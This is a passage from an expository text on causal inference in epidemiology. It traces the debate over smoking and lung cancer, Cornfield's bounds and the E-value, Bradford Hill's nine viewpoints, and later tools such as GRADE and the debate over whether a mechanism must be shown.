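Two eminent statisticians still disputed that smoking caused lung cancer. One was Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of modern statistics, including the randomised experiment, in which researchers decide by lot who receives a treatment. No such experiment had been done on smoking. Fisher suggested that some people inherit traits that both incline them to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. He pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins did, which suggested that genes influence smoking.

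This was a reasonable objection. The inherited constitution plays the same part as the old building in the solvent factory, except that nobody could sort people by an undiscovered gene. But the evidence from twins made it likely only that genes affect smoking, and did not show that the same genes cause lung cancer.

The theory also did not easily explain the rise in deaths, since a population's genes hardly change in 25 years. Fisher could have replied that the disposition had always existed and that better diagnosis had revealed the cancers, but then he would have needed to explain Stocks's figures for country districts. Evidence from people who stopped smoking is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since stopping does not change their genes. Jha reports that former smokers have only about a quarter of the excess risk of death that current smokers have, and that people who stop before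 the age of 40 avoid nearly all of it. A defender of Fisher could say that people with a weaker disposition find it easier to stop, but would then have to explain why the benefit depends on the age at which they stop.

Fisher based his second objection on the 1950 study itself. If smoke causes lung cancer, smokers who inhale should be at greater risk. But 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers among the controls. Taken at face value, these figures implied that inhaling protected smokers against lung cancer.

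Doll and Hill had reported this anomaly themselves. The apparent protection from inhaling disappeared when they compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed and allowed for age and sex, but that didn't explain why inhaling made no difference. They suggested waiting until somebody knew the size of the smoke particles that carry the carcinogen, since that would determine where in the lung it settles. Here, not knowing the mechanism did matter, because they couldn't tell whether the finding counted against their conclusion. Later data helped more. According to Parascandola and colleagues, the 1964 committee found that risk rose with inhalation in almost every study with adequate data.

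Joseph Berkson, of the Mayo Clinic, worried about how people ended up in the studies. In 1946 he had shown that selection into hospital can create an association that does not exist outside it. Suppose half of all adults smoke, smoking is harmless, and everyone with lung cancer goes to hospital. Half of the lung cancer patients will then be smokers. But if non-smokers with other illnesses are twice as likely as smokers to go to hospital, only a third of the other patients will be smokers. The odds of smoking are 1 among the cancer patients and 0.5 among the other patients, so a hospital study that used the other patients as controls would report an odds ratio of 2 even though smoking had no effect.

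This effect could produce an odds ratio of 14 only if non-smokers went to hospital 14 times as readily as smokers. The same would have to be true for every type of illness, since all five disease groups in the London study had similar smoking habits. The doctors' study avoided the problem because it did not recruit people through hospitals.

Berkson also doubted the cohort studies, because people who are already ill may not answer a questionnaire. If illness discourages smokers and non-smokers to different degrees, death rates in the first few years will be misleading. This bias fades as the people who were ill at the start die. Doll and Peto followed 34,440 male doctors for twenty years, during which 10,072 died (*Mortality in relation to smoking*, 1976). Among men under 70, cigarette smokers were still dying at about twice the rate of lifelong non-smokers.

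Berkson also thought it suspicious that smokers died more often of so many different diseases, which might point to a flaw common to all the comparisons. But if such a flaw had doubled smokers' apparent death rate from every disease, correcting for it would only reduce the relative risk of lung cancer from 10.8 to 5.4.

Berkson also demanded a mechanism. A 1959 Newsweek article, reproduced on the archive page *Diagnosis* (2022), reported his remark that no statistical study had yet defined the biology of lung cancer. That was true, but it did not explain the figures by anything other than smoking. Berkson continued to disagree after 1964.

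### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield, with Haenszel and four other co-authors, responded to Fisher in *Smoking and lung cancer*. Without looking for the gene Fisher had proposed, they argued that any hidden cause would have to be implausibly strong to explain the association.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some trait explains the whole association. Let p1 be the share of smokers who have the trait and p0 the share of non-smokers who have it. People without the trait have a risk r of lung cancer, and people with it have a risk g times as high. The average risks are then:

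smokers: r × [1 + p1(g − 1)]

non-smokers: r × [1 + p0(g − 1)]

Dividing the first by the second gives the relative risk that a study would report:

R = [1 + p1(g − 1)] / [1 + p0(g − 1)]

In the solvent factory, for example, 80% of the handlers and 10% of the other workers worked in the old building, which multiplied the risk by 5. The formula gives a relative risk of 4.2/1.4 = 3, the same as the investigators found.

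Now multiply the bottom of the fraction by p1 and the top by p0:

p1 × bottom = p1 + p0p1(g − 1)

p0 × top = p0 + p0p1(g − 1)

The last terms are identical, and p1 is larger than p0 because the trait is more common among smokers. So p1 × bottom is larger than p0 × top, which means R is smaller than p1/p0, however dangerous the trait is. To explain a relative risk of R, the trait must therefore be more than R times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

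R also cannot exceed g, because the top of the fraction is at most g and the bottom is at least 1. So the trait must multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least as much as smoking appears to.

For a trait found in 60% of smokers to account for the 1964 figure of 10.8, at most 0.60/10.8, or about 5.6%, of non-smokers could have it. This limit assumes that practically nobody without the trait gets lung cancer. A trait with a weaker effect would have to be even rarer among non-smokers.

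| How much the trait multiplies the risk | Share of non-smokers who could have it, if 60% of smokers do |
|---|---|
| 15 times | Cannot explain 10.8 at all |
| 20 times | 0.8% |
| 50 times | 3.7% |
| Without limit | 5.6% |

With the lowest relative risk from the seven cohort studies, 4.9, the limit rises from 5.6% to about 12%, which is still a very large difference between smokers and non-smokers. If the relative risk for heavy smokers is 25, at most 4% of non-smokers could have the trait, even if every heavy smoker had it. The trait would also have to become more common with each step up in the number of cigarettes smoked.

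Hymowitz (2012), in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*, quotes the 1959 conclusion that no agent so strongly associated with lung cancer "has been found or suggested". That is slightly overstated, since Fisher had suggested one, but neither he nor anyone else had shown that it came close to the required strength. The argument does not prove that no such trait exists, but it shows that Fisher's explanation requires a gene at least eleven times as common in smokers. That claim needs evidence, even though it is easy to believe that some gene may be involved.

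### The E-value

The E-value is a modern version of this argument, and textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) now teach it. Cornfield's two conditions are each necessary, but barely meeting both is not enough. A trait that is *a* times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by *g* can produce a relative risk of at most *ag*/(*a* + *g* − 1), reached when every smoker has the trait. If *a* and *g* are both 10.8, the maximum is about 5.7.

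The E-value is the strength that both links would need if they were equally strong. Setting a and g both equal to E gives E²/(2E − 1) = R, and solving for E gives:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

For a relative risk of 10.8, the E-value is about 21. To explain the whole association, a confounder would have to be about 21 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and also multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 21. If one of these ratios is smaller, the other has to be larger.

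For R = 2 the E-value is only about 3.4, and ordinary confounders can be that strong. Suppose that alcohol has no effect on lung cancer, but that 60% of drinkers smoke and only 25% of non-drinkers do. If smoking multiplies the risk by 10.8, drinkers will get lung cancer at about twice the rate of non-drinkers. Researchers who had not asked about smoking might conclude that alcohol causes lung cancer.

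The E-value does not give the probability that a confounder exists, so someone still has to judge whether a trait of that strength is plausible, which depends on the subject. The E-value also does not account for other kinds of error, so a study with badly chosen controls could have a large E-value and still be wrong. The textbook discusses the criticism that the E-value is only a transformation of the relative risk. Two studies with a relative risk of 3 have the same E-value, even if one measured twenty possible confounders and the other measured none.

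A small E-value does not show that an exposure is harmless. The cohort studies available in 1964 gave a pooled relative risk of 1.9 for bladder cancer, which corresponds to an E-value of about 3.2. The 1964 committee did not conclude that smoking caused bladder cancer, but later research clearly linked the two.

### Official conclusions and the first measures

Official bodies reached their conclusions about lung cancer over seven years.

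| Year | Body | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | US Study Group on Smoking and Health | Smoking is a cause of the rise in one common type of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| 1957 | US Surgeon General | The evidence increasingly points to excessive smoking as one of the causes of lung cancer |
| 1959 | US Surgeon General | Smoking is the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer |
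| 1962 | Royal College of Physicians, London | Cigarette smoking is a cause of lung cancer |
| 1964 | Advisory committee to the US Surgeon General | Cigarette smoking causes cancer of the lung and larynx in men |

The Study Group, whose members belonged to two health charities and two federal research institutes, made the first and most strongly worded statement. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues admitted that researchers still had more to learn, but rejected the idea that judgment should wait until all the evidence was in. They thought scientists would generally have considered the case settled without the power of the tobacco industry.

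In June 1961 four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. His administration hesitated because experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer smoking caused and how much an anti-smoking campaign could prevent. Surgeon General Luther Terry instead appointed a committee to review the evidence, but did not ask it to recommend policy. He wrote in the foreword to the committee's 1964 report, the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, that much new data had accumulated since 1959.

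Terry's staff drew up a list of about 150 scientists who had taken no public position on smoking. Medical associations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, which represented the manufacturers, could each strike off any name for any reason. The ten people Terry chose included only one epidemiologist and one statistician. This selection process made it hard for the industry to dismiss the members as biased when they concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, though some campaigners had seen the review as another delay.

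When the committee reached this conclusion, animal experiments with tobacco smoke had produced no lung tumours, except possibly in dogs. The first measures were modest. Britain stopped cigarette advertising on television in August 1965. That year the US Congress passed a law requiring cigarette packets to warn, from January 1966, that smoking "may be hazardous" to health. American radio and television carried cigarette advertisements until January 1971.

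Jha notes that the share of adults who smoke began to fall steadily around the time of the 1962 and 1964 reports. The timing alone cannot show how much of the decline the reports caused. Cigarette sales peaked in 1963 in the United States, but between 1975 and 1980 in Britain and Canada.

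## Judging causation with Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

The 1964 committee needed a way to decide which associations were causal. Doctors' rules for infectious diseases, which went back to Robert Koch, required investigators to isolate a parasite and produce the disease with it in a laboratory. Nobody could do this for cancers that smokers develop over decades. The committee therefore stated in advance that it would consider the consistency, strength, specificity, timing and coherence of each association. A year later Hill gave his lecture to doctors in industry, who might notice that workers in a dusty trade kept falling ill and have to decide whether the dust was responsible. He offered nine viewpoints, including the committee's five.

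### The nine viewpoints

Hill put the strength of the association first. In the eighteenth century Percivall Pott noticed how often chimney sweeps developed cancer of the scrotum. Even in the early twentieth century, sweeps died of it at about 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils, and it is hard to think of anything else in a sweep's life that could explain such a difference. Smokers, by contrast, died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. Hill believed smoking was a cause there too, but he could easily imagine that diet or lack of exercise played a part.

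A weak association can still be causal. Few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium get meningitis, although the bacterium causes it. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain that the strength of a cause depends on the prevalence of the other factors it needs to produce the disease. Suppose that a chemical gives a disease to everyone with a certain gene and does nothing to anyone else, and that 1% of people get the disease without exposure. In a town where 2% of people have the gene, about 3% of those exposed fall ill, so the relative risk is about 3. In a town where 20% have it, the relative risk is about 21, although the chemical acts on the body in the same way in both towns.

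Consistency means that different people have found the association in different places and by different methods. Hill gave most weight to agreement between different methods, such as the case-control and cohort studies of smoking. But a real cause can produce inconsistent results. A blood transfusion can transmit HIV only if the blood contains the virus, so accurate studies from a country with clean blood and a country with contaminated blood would disagree.

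Studies that agree can also mislead. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* cites a review of 46 studies, most of which linked paracetamol in pregnancy to disorders of brain development in the child. But a large cohort study found no significant association, and comparisons between siblings have raised doubts about the others. Siblings share parents and usually a home. If children exposed to paracetamol in the womb are as likely to be autistic as their unexposed siblings, something about the family may explain the association in the other studies. The illness the mother took the drug for may also explain it.

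Hill returned to the Welsh nickel refiners to illustrate specificity. Their excess deaths were confined to two cancers and to men in the chemical processes. He warned against relying too heavily on specificity. Milk used to spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, and before anyone knew about bacteria, a doctor who insisted that one cause must have one effect would have wrongly concluded that milk was not to blame. Berkson and others objected that smokers died more often of many diseases. Hill replied that if smoking raised deaths from other causes by 10 to 50% and from lung cancer by 900 to 1,000%, the difference in size was itself a kind of specificity.

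Temporality means that the cause must come before the effect. Hill asked whether some occupations promote tuberculosis or whether people who are prone to the disease, or already have it, end up in those occupations. Höfler (2005) argues in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* that temporality is the only true requirement on the list, and that Hill missed this when he said that none of the nine was indispensable. The order of events can be hard to establish. Shimonovich and colleagues point out that undiagnosed tuberculosis might isolate people socially and lead them to drink, so in a survey of newly diagnosed patients, drinking could look like a cause of the disease when it is an effect. An exposure can also come before an illness without causing it, as the harmless solvent did in the imaginary factory.

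A biological gradient exists if more exposure brings more disease. Among the British doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24 and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill thought this gradient added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers died more often. Yet some causes work only above a threshold, as allergens can. Höfler also cites research that found no gradient between the dose of inhaled steroids and lung function in people with asthma. Confounders can also create a gradient. If people in more crowded housing drink more and catch more tuberculosis, then tuberculosis will rise with drinking even if alcohol has no effect.

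Hill thought biological plausibility was helpful in judging a suspected cause, but he was convinced that nobody could demand it, because "what is biologically plausible depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". Pott had no biological knowledge to support his observation about chimney sweeps. A nineteenth-century prize essayist included among his "absurd" associations a passenger who caught typhus on an emigrant ship and blamed the vermin on the bodies of the sick. Body lice do in fact spread typhus. The twentieth-century evidence that rubella in pregnancy harms the child also came before any biological knowledge to support it.

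Plausibility can also be too easy to claim. Phillips and Goodman (2006), in *Causal criteria and counterfactuals; nothing more (or less) than scientific common sense*, remark that researchers seem able to concoct a biological story for any association in their data. Höfler cites a safeguard from the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, who give far more credit to an explanation that predicted the association than to one devised afterwards.

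Coherence is close to plausibility. An association is plausible if somebody can imagine a mechanism that would produce it, and coherent if it does not seriously conflict with what people already know about the disease. Hill's example was that smoking fitted both the rise in lung cancer over a generation and the difference in rates between men and women. But existing knowledge may be wrong or may not apply. Rodents tolerated thalidomide, which seemed to conflict with the idea that the drug was dangerous, but the doctors who suspected it were right.

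Hill used "experiment" mainly to mean taking preventive action and watching what happened. If a disease becomes less frequent after an employer reduces the dust or people stop smoking, that may be the strongest support for causation. It can still mislead if something else changes at the same time. For example, a factory's managers might replace a solvent and move everyone out of the old building in the same month, then credit the new solvent with the fall in lung disease. Laboratory experiments can also go wrong, and Rothman and Greenland mention the failure of cold fusion.

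Finally, Hill thought it sometimes fair to judge by analogy. Given the known effects of thalidomide and rubella, he would accept slighter but similar evidence against another drug or viral infection in pregnancy. This reasoning has risks, as shown by Bendectin, another morning-sickness drug, which was suspected and later cleared. Rothman and Greenland, whom Höfler quotes, object that imaginative scientists can find analogies everywhere.

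Hill meant these viewpoints to help people decide whether any other explanation of the facts was as likely as cause and effect, or more likely. He said that none of them could provide indisputable evidence for or against causation, and that "none can be required as a sine qua non".

He also left statistical significance off the list. Decades earlier he had found that cotton workers who cleaned the raw fibre had over three times as much respiratory illness as others in the same mills, but no more illness of other kinds. He published 36 tables without a single significance test, because the difference was too clear to need one. Fedak, Bernal and colleagues (2015), in *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century*, claim that significance has since replaced the size of an association as the accepted measure of its strength. This reverses Hill's view, and their own example shows why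 significance is a poor substitute for size. One team studied 106 workers at a flavourings factory and found that lung function declined 2.8 times as fast in the more exposed jobs, a statistically significant difference. A second team reanalysed the data, allowing for the similarity between repeated measurements of the same person, and found nothing significant.

### Four cancers in two reports

Hill's lecture does not show how people use such a list to reach a verdict. Parascandola and colleagues examined this by comparing the 1964 report with a 1982 Surgeon General's report that used the same five criteria. For each of four cancers, they pooled the case-control studies.

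| Report and cancer | Pooled odds ratio, case-control studies | Relative risk, cohort studies | Judged causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, lung | 5.43 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 1964, larynx | 4.52 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 1964, oesophagus | 2.38 | 3.4 | No |
| 1964, bladder | 2.28 | 1.9 | No |
| 1982, oesophagus | 3.11 | 1.8 to 6.4 (range) | Yes |
| 1982, bladder | 2.02 | 1.4 to 2.9 (range) | No |

Smoking is now accepted as a cause of all four, and Parascandola and colleagues cite a 1986 monograph from the International Agency for Research on Cancer for this. The 1964 committee therefore missed two causal links, and one of them was still unrecognized in the 1982 report.

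Every association the two groups accepted had a pooled odds ratio above 3, and every one they rejected had a ratio below 3, though neither report set such a threshold. Every cancer they accepted also had supporting studies of human tissue, and no rejected one did. Strength and coherence apparently mattered most in their judgements.

Consistency counted for less. In 1982, 16 of 18 studies of bladder cancer were positive, a better record than the 14 of 17 that had been enough for cancer of the larynx in 1964. The 1964 report mentioned specificity and timing only for lung cancer. The committee may have considered them privately for other diseases, but stating criteria in advance is meant to let outsiders check how they were used.

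The verdict on the oesophagus changed after new evidence appeared. By 1982 there were nine case-control studies instead of six, and researchers had found fewer deaths from the disease among Mormons and Seventh-day Adventists, who rarely smoke. The evidence on the bladder had grown similarly, from four case-control studies to ten, but the odds ratio had slipped from 2.28 to 2.02. The added studies had made the estimate more precise but not larger, and more research of this kind will not persuade reviewers of a small effect if they mainly want a large one.

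The 1982 report also counted it against smoking that bladder cancer had other causes, such as exposures at work. Rothman and Greenland show why this is a poor argument. In their invented figures for cancer of the head and neck, the yearly rate per 100,000 is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, 9 of every 12 cases would not have happened without smoking, and 8 of every 12 would not have happened without alcohol. The shares add up to more than 100% because many of the cases needed both, so finding another cause does not show that smoking caused fewer cases.

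There was still reason for caution about bladder cancer, since an ordinary confounder can double a risk. Parascandola and colleagues suggest that the committee's standard was perhaps too high for the modest effects that epidemiologists now study. But their comparison can't show where the standard should have been. All four associations turned out to be causal, so a committee that accepted everything would have been right about all of them. Measuring how often the criteria lead to accepting a false cause would require associations that turned out to be spurious.

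### Criteria that nobody can score

Phillips and Goodman argue that Hill's list can't work as a set of criteria, because nobody has said when each item is met or how to combine the results. Some researchers have made their own rule. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2019 paper, awards one point for each viewpoint and rates confidence in causation as high at seven or more. Temporality counts no more than analogy under this rule, so an exposure that came after the disease could still score eight points and be rated a probable cause with high confidence.

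Without an agreed rule for applying the list, different people can reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Parascandola and colleagues refer to earlier research in which reviewers dropped or altered criteria without giving reasons. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects*, which applies the viewpoints to possible psychiatric effects of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, calls such evaluations "narrative and interpretative". The lack of a rule also prevents anyone from validating the list as they would a blood test, by counting how often it gives the right answer. Reps and colleagues could test their drug-safety program only because they had first turned five of the viewpoints into exact measurements.

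Rothman and Greenland would give up causal criteria. They think epidemiologists should measure the size of an effect, with its uncertainty, instead of working through a list to decide whether the effect exists. Phillips and Goodman see more value in Hill's viewpoints, which they think teach scientific common sense. For example, someone whose study contradicts all previous ones should usually conclude that their own study is probably wrong. But they agree with Höfler that the list becomes less useful as the system under study becomes more complicated, which is when people most want help.

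### Modern versions

Höfler's remedy is to ask, for each viewpoint, what one would expect to see if the exposure were a cause and if it weren't. In an example he takes from Noel Weiss, if helmets protect riders, those who wear them should have fewer head injuries than those who don't, but about as many broken legs. If they also have fewer broken legs, helmet wearers are probably more careful. This approach keeps specificity useful by replacing the assumption that a cause has one effect with a prediction that the exposure will not affect a particular outcome. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control.

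The same approach can separate rival explanations. Women who took oestrogen after the menopause had more cancer of the womb lining, and two critics proposed that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which led women to see a doctor and have their cancers found early. If so, the risk should have been greatest among women who had only just started taking it. Rothman and Greenland report that the risk was the same in short-term and long-term users, so early detection could explain only a few of the cases. Equal risks did not quite fit the causal theory either, since a carcinogen should do more harm the longer somebody takes it.

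Causal diagrams make such predictions easier to find. Investigators draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the tuberculosis example used by Shimonovich and colleagues, arrows run from overcrowded housing to drinking and to tuberculosis. Overcrowding also spreads head lice, but drinking does not. Investigators can adjust their figures for overcrowding and check whether drinkers still have more lice. If they do, the adjustment was incomplete, and the remaining association between drinking and tuberculosis is also suspect. A diagram's accuracy depends on the knowledge of whoever drew it, and it can't show how large an effect is. A suitable negative control, such as head lice in this example, is not always available, since most things associated with overcrowding, such as malnutrition and smoking, also affect tuberculosis.

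GRADE, which many medical guideline writers use to rate evidence, comes closest to a scoring rule. Reviewers place a body of evidence at one of four levels of certainty. Randomised trials start at the highest level and other studies at the second lowest. Reviewers then raise the rating for a large effect, a dose-response gradient, or confounding that would have hidden an effect rather than created one. They lower it for bias, imprecise results, unexplained disagreement between studies, evidence that does not quite fit the question, and signs of unpublished results. Agreement between studies does not raise the rating, because the studies may share a bias.

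GRADE counts a relative risk between 2 and 5 as large, and a higher one can raise the certainty rating by two levels. In the 1964 cohort figures, the relative risk for lung cancer was 10.8, so the evidence would rise from low certainty to high unless other faults lowered it. The relative risk for bladder cancer was 1.9, just too small to raise the rating, so the evidence would need a convincing dose-response gradient to reach even moderate certainty. GRADE makes the reasoning clearer, but it would probably have left the 1964 verdicts much the same.

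Miao (2025), in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies*, turns specificity into a formal test. It requires data on several exposures and several diseases at once, and it assumes that each exposure causes only some of the diseases and each disease has only some of the exposures among its causes. In the simplest version, the association between an exposure and a disease is a sum:

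observed association = causal effect + (exposure's link to the confounder × confounder's effect on the disease)

An invented example with three chemicals, four diseases and one hidden confounder shows how this helps. The numbers measure how strongly each chemical is associated with each disease.

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 | Disease 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
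| Chemical B | 2 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Chemical C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

If none of the chemicals affected any of the diseases, the confounder would make every row a multiple of every other row. Row C is three times row A. Row B is twice row A except for disease 3, where the figure is 11 instead of the expected 6. The natural conclusion is that chemical B causes disease 3 and adds 5 to the association.

The method assumes that no more than half of the exposures affect disease 3. Without this assumption, the confounder could affect the disease more strongly than it appears to, with A and C both protecting against the disease by just enough to hide this. The assumption rules this out because two of the three chemicals would then affect the disease.

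Miao's assumption is about which effects really exist, whereas Hill's viewpoint was about which associations people observe. Smoking as a whole violates the assumption because it causes so many diseases. But tobacco smoke contains over 7,000 chemicals, and some are much more selective. Researchers strongly implicate certain nitrosamines in lung cancer, and 4-aminobiphenyl may contribute to bladder cancer. Researchers still have to judge in advance how many effects are possible. In 1964, nobody had measurements of individual chemicals in thousands of smokers.

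### Obesity and asthma in 2026

Combining the viewpoints with newer tools can still leave room for argument. In *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) asked whether obesity causes a type of asthma that begins late, has no allergic origin and responds poorly to steroids. They concluded that the evidence satisfied all nine viewpoints to varying degrees and strongly supported a causal contribution, but they rated its certainty as only moderate under GRADE.

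Their case for strength is weaker than it looks. They report relative risks and odds ratios from 1.4 to 6.8, with E-values of 4.8 and 13.1, and argue that ordinary confounders are rarely that strong. But the two E-values come from studies published in 1999 and 2001, and the larger one depends on girls in a single cohort, for whom the odds ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.4 to 19.4. A Finnish study of 59,668 adults, published in 2024, found risks about 1.6 times as high in obese people. The E-value for that result is about 2.6, and for the lowest estimate, 1.4, it is about 2.1. Confounders that strong are not rare, although the Finnish team adjusted for smoking and physical activity.

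Specificity and temporality also depend partly on how the disease is defined. Obesity contributes to many illnesses, so Leija-Martinez and colleagues count specificity as met only for this type of asthma. But they take their description of the type from earlier researchers, who distinguished it partly by obesity coming before the asthma. Shimonovich and colleagues note that specificity in epidemiology usually arises when people define the outcome by the exposure.

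The best evidence that obesity causes some asthma comes from genetics. Some people inherit gene variants that tend to make them heavier, and because inheritance is nearly random, comparing them with other people resembles a randomised trial. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, gave a relative risk of asthma of about 1.05 for each extra unit of body mass index. That is about 1.28 over five units, close to the 1.32 that ordinary studies found. The agreement is good evidence of causation because diet or income would not easily distort both methods to the same degree.

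This evidence is weaker for the particular type of asthma in question. Leija-Martinez and colleagues say the main thing missing is a genetic study that separates the types. They also describe a chain of twelve layers from fat tissue to the lining of the airways, based partly on laboratory work they identify as their own. Whether readers accept their conclusion now or wait for the genetic study will probably depend on how convincing they find that chain.

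## Deciding whether a mechanism must be shown first

Hill thought that a plausible mechanism should not be required before accepting a cause. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued for a stricter rule. To establish a causal claim in medicine, they held, investigators normally have to establish both that the suspected cause and effect are suitably correlated and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. Philosophers have disputed this Russo-Williamson thesis ever since. If it is right, the people who blamed thalidomide in 1961 and cigarettes in 1964 either knew more about mechanisms than they seemed to or claimed more than they had established.

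In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) calls two things suitably correlated if they remain associated after investigators allow for every plausible confounder. A mechanism, in this account, can be a system of parts that work together, such as the heart pumping blood, or a process that carries a signal, such as a pacemaker's pulse travelling down its lead. Investigators have established a claim when they may use it as evidence for further claims. Establishing a claim requires high confidence that it is true and that later findings will not overturn it, but an established claim can still be false. In Williamson's example, researchers had established that stress was the main cause of stomach ulcers, and further work showed that it was not.

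The word "normally" allows for exceptions. If a patient develops a blood clot because nobody gave her a drug, no chain of steps leads from the missing drug to the clot, since a missing drug does nothing.

### What a mechanism adds to a correlation

Russo and Williamson argue mainly that two things can be correlated for many reasons besides causation. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013), which Russo and Williamson co-wrote, defends their thesis and gives several examples. The table adds the tuberculosis example from earlier.

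| Why two things go together | Example | Knowledge that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A third factor affects both | Drinking and tuberculosis, if overcrowding leads to both | How tuberculosis spreads |
| The supposed effect is the cause | Mud and rain | How rain forms |
| Both happen to be rising | Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice | That nothing connects them |
| They are the same thing under two names | Consumption and scrofula | That both are tuberculosis |

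Knowing about mechanisms also helps investigators decide what to measure. In the solvent factory, anyone who knew what inhaled dust does to lungs would have considered the old building early.

Williamson gives mobile phones as a real example. The largest study considered by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) linked the highest levels of call time to certain cancers, and a large Swedish study found a similar link. But the evidence for any mechanism was weak, and IARC's experts thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation. They did not consider causation established, but they did not rule it out.

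A more extreme example is a trial that Leonard Leibovici published in 2001, partly as a joke. He randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 into two groups. In 2000, somebody said a short prayer for one of the groups. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Williamson argues that anyone who ranks randomised trials above all knowledge of mechanisms ought to accept this result. People reject it because a prayer cannot shorten a fever that ended years earlier.

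Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, replies that one can reject the trial on its own terms. The groups did not differ significantly in deaths, the main outcome. It is unclear whether Leibovici had chosen the other outcomes in advance, and the typical hospital stay differed by only a day. These criticisms are fair, but most doctors would want a better trial of a drug if its first trial had the same faults, while hardly anyone would fund a better trial of prayers for past patients, because of what people already know about causes and time.

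Odds can express this without requiring a mechanism. Suppose a trial's result is 20 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. A reader who gave an ordinary drug an even chance beforehand should now put the odds at 20 to 1, or about 95%. A reader who gave the prayers one chance in a million should now give them about one in 50,000. On this account, an implausible mechanism lowers the starting odds, but enough good data could in principle make up for it. Williamson mentions this approach but points out that critics can call the starting figure subjective. That is a weakness, though deciding whether a mechanism is "established" also takes judgement.

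Clarke and colleagues also support the thesis with history. In 1892 cholera struck Hamburg but largely spared Altona, which lay downstream and drew its water from a river carrying Hamburg's sewage. Altona filtered its water slowly through sand, while Hamburg did not filter its own. Robert Koch's opponents doubted that filtering prevented cholera. Koch then counted the bacteria in the water before and after filtration and showed that the sand removed them, and his view became generally accepted. John Snow had made a similar comparison between water companies 38 years earlier, without identifying the bacterium.

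Much of a mechanism can also be known before an experiment settles doubts about the cause. In 1863 Casimir Davaine suggested that a microbe caused anthrax, and over the next two decades Koch and Louis Pasteur worked out much of how it did so. Doubts ended only in 1881, when Pasteur vaccinated 25 of 50 sheep and gave all 50 a fatal dose of the bacteria. All the unvaccinated sheep died. One vaccinated sheep also died, but from complications of pregnancy.

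These stories are good evidence of what convinced nineteenth-century scientists, but weaker evidence of what should have convinced them, because Koch's opponents may have been too stubborn.

### Carrying a finding to new populations

Investigators seldom study the people they want to protect. Clinical trials often leave out the very old, the very ill and pregnant women, and much of the evidence on poisons comes from rats. To apply a result from rats to people, investigators have to know that the two species are alike in the relevant ways. It can seem impossible to know this without already knowing what the poison does to people.

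Williamson adopts the philosopher Daniel Steel's way around this circle. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare the animal with people only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ, such as when enzymes break the chemical down. Thalidomide illustrates the idea in hindsight, since the protein it binds to differs between rodents and people.

IARC has compared mechanisms in animals and people both to extend animal findings to people and to decide against doing so. When it evaluated benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical found in soot and tobacco smoke, no study had measured both people's exposure to it and their rates of cancer. But experiments had shown that it caused cancer in animals and how, and there was excellent evidence that the same steps occur in people, so the agency classed it as a human carcinogen. Researchers had also shown that d-limonene, which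 gives oranges their smell, caused cancer in male rats. That process depended on a protein found only in male rats, so the agency did not extend the finding to people.

Such reasoning can change as knowledge grows. By 1982 researchers had established that DEHP, a plastic softener, caused cancer in animals. In 2000 the agency lowered its rating for people because new evidence suggested that DEHP produced liver tumours in rats and mice by a route not relevant to humans. By 2011 researchers had found that DEHP also acted by other routes, some of them relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again.

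The same problem arises with policies. Clarke and colleagues describe a nutrition programme that improved children's health in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu by changing what mothers did. A very similar programme in Bangladesh largely failed. They blame planners for neglecting differences in social structure between the two places. Randomised trials in Tamil Nadu, however good, could not have revealed that Bangladeshi families work differently.

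This argument shows that mechanisms matter a lot when investigators have to extrapolate. It gives less support to the general rule, because investigators sometimes study the people they are worried about. The studies of smoking were of men, so nobody had to extrapolate from rats to judge whether it harms men. The Surgeon General's committee did face this problem with women, for whom it had less evidence, and its 1964 conclusion on lung cancer covered only men.

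### Existence, details and methods

Much of the disagreement comes from two confusions that the philosopher Phyllis Illari, another of Clarke's co-authors, tried to clear up in 2011.

Someone can know that a mechanism exists without knowing its steps. Doctors still do not understand well how general anaesthetics work, but nobody doubts that the drugs make patients unconscious by acting on the brain. Russo and Williamson ask only for confidence that some mechanism exists, though many of their critics have taken them to require the details.

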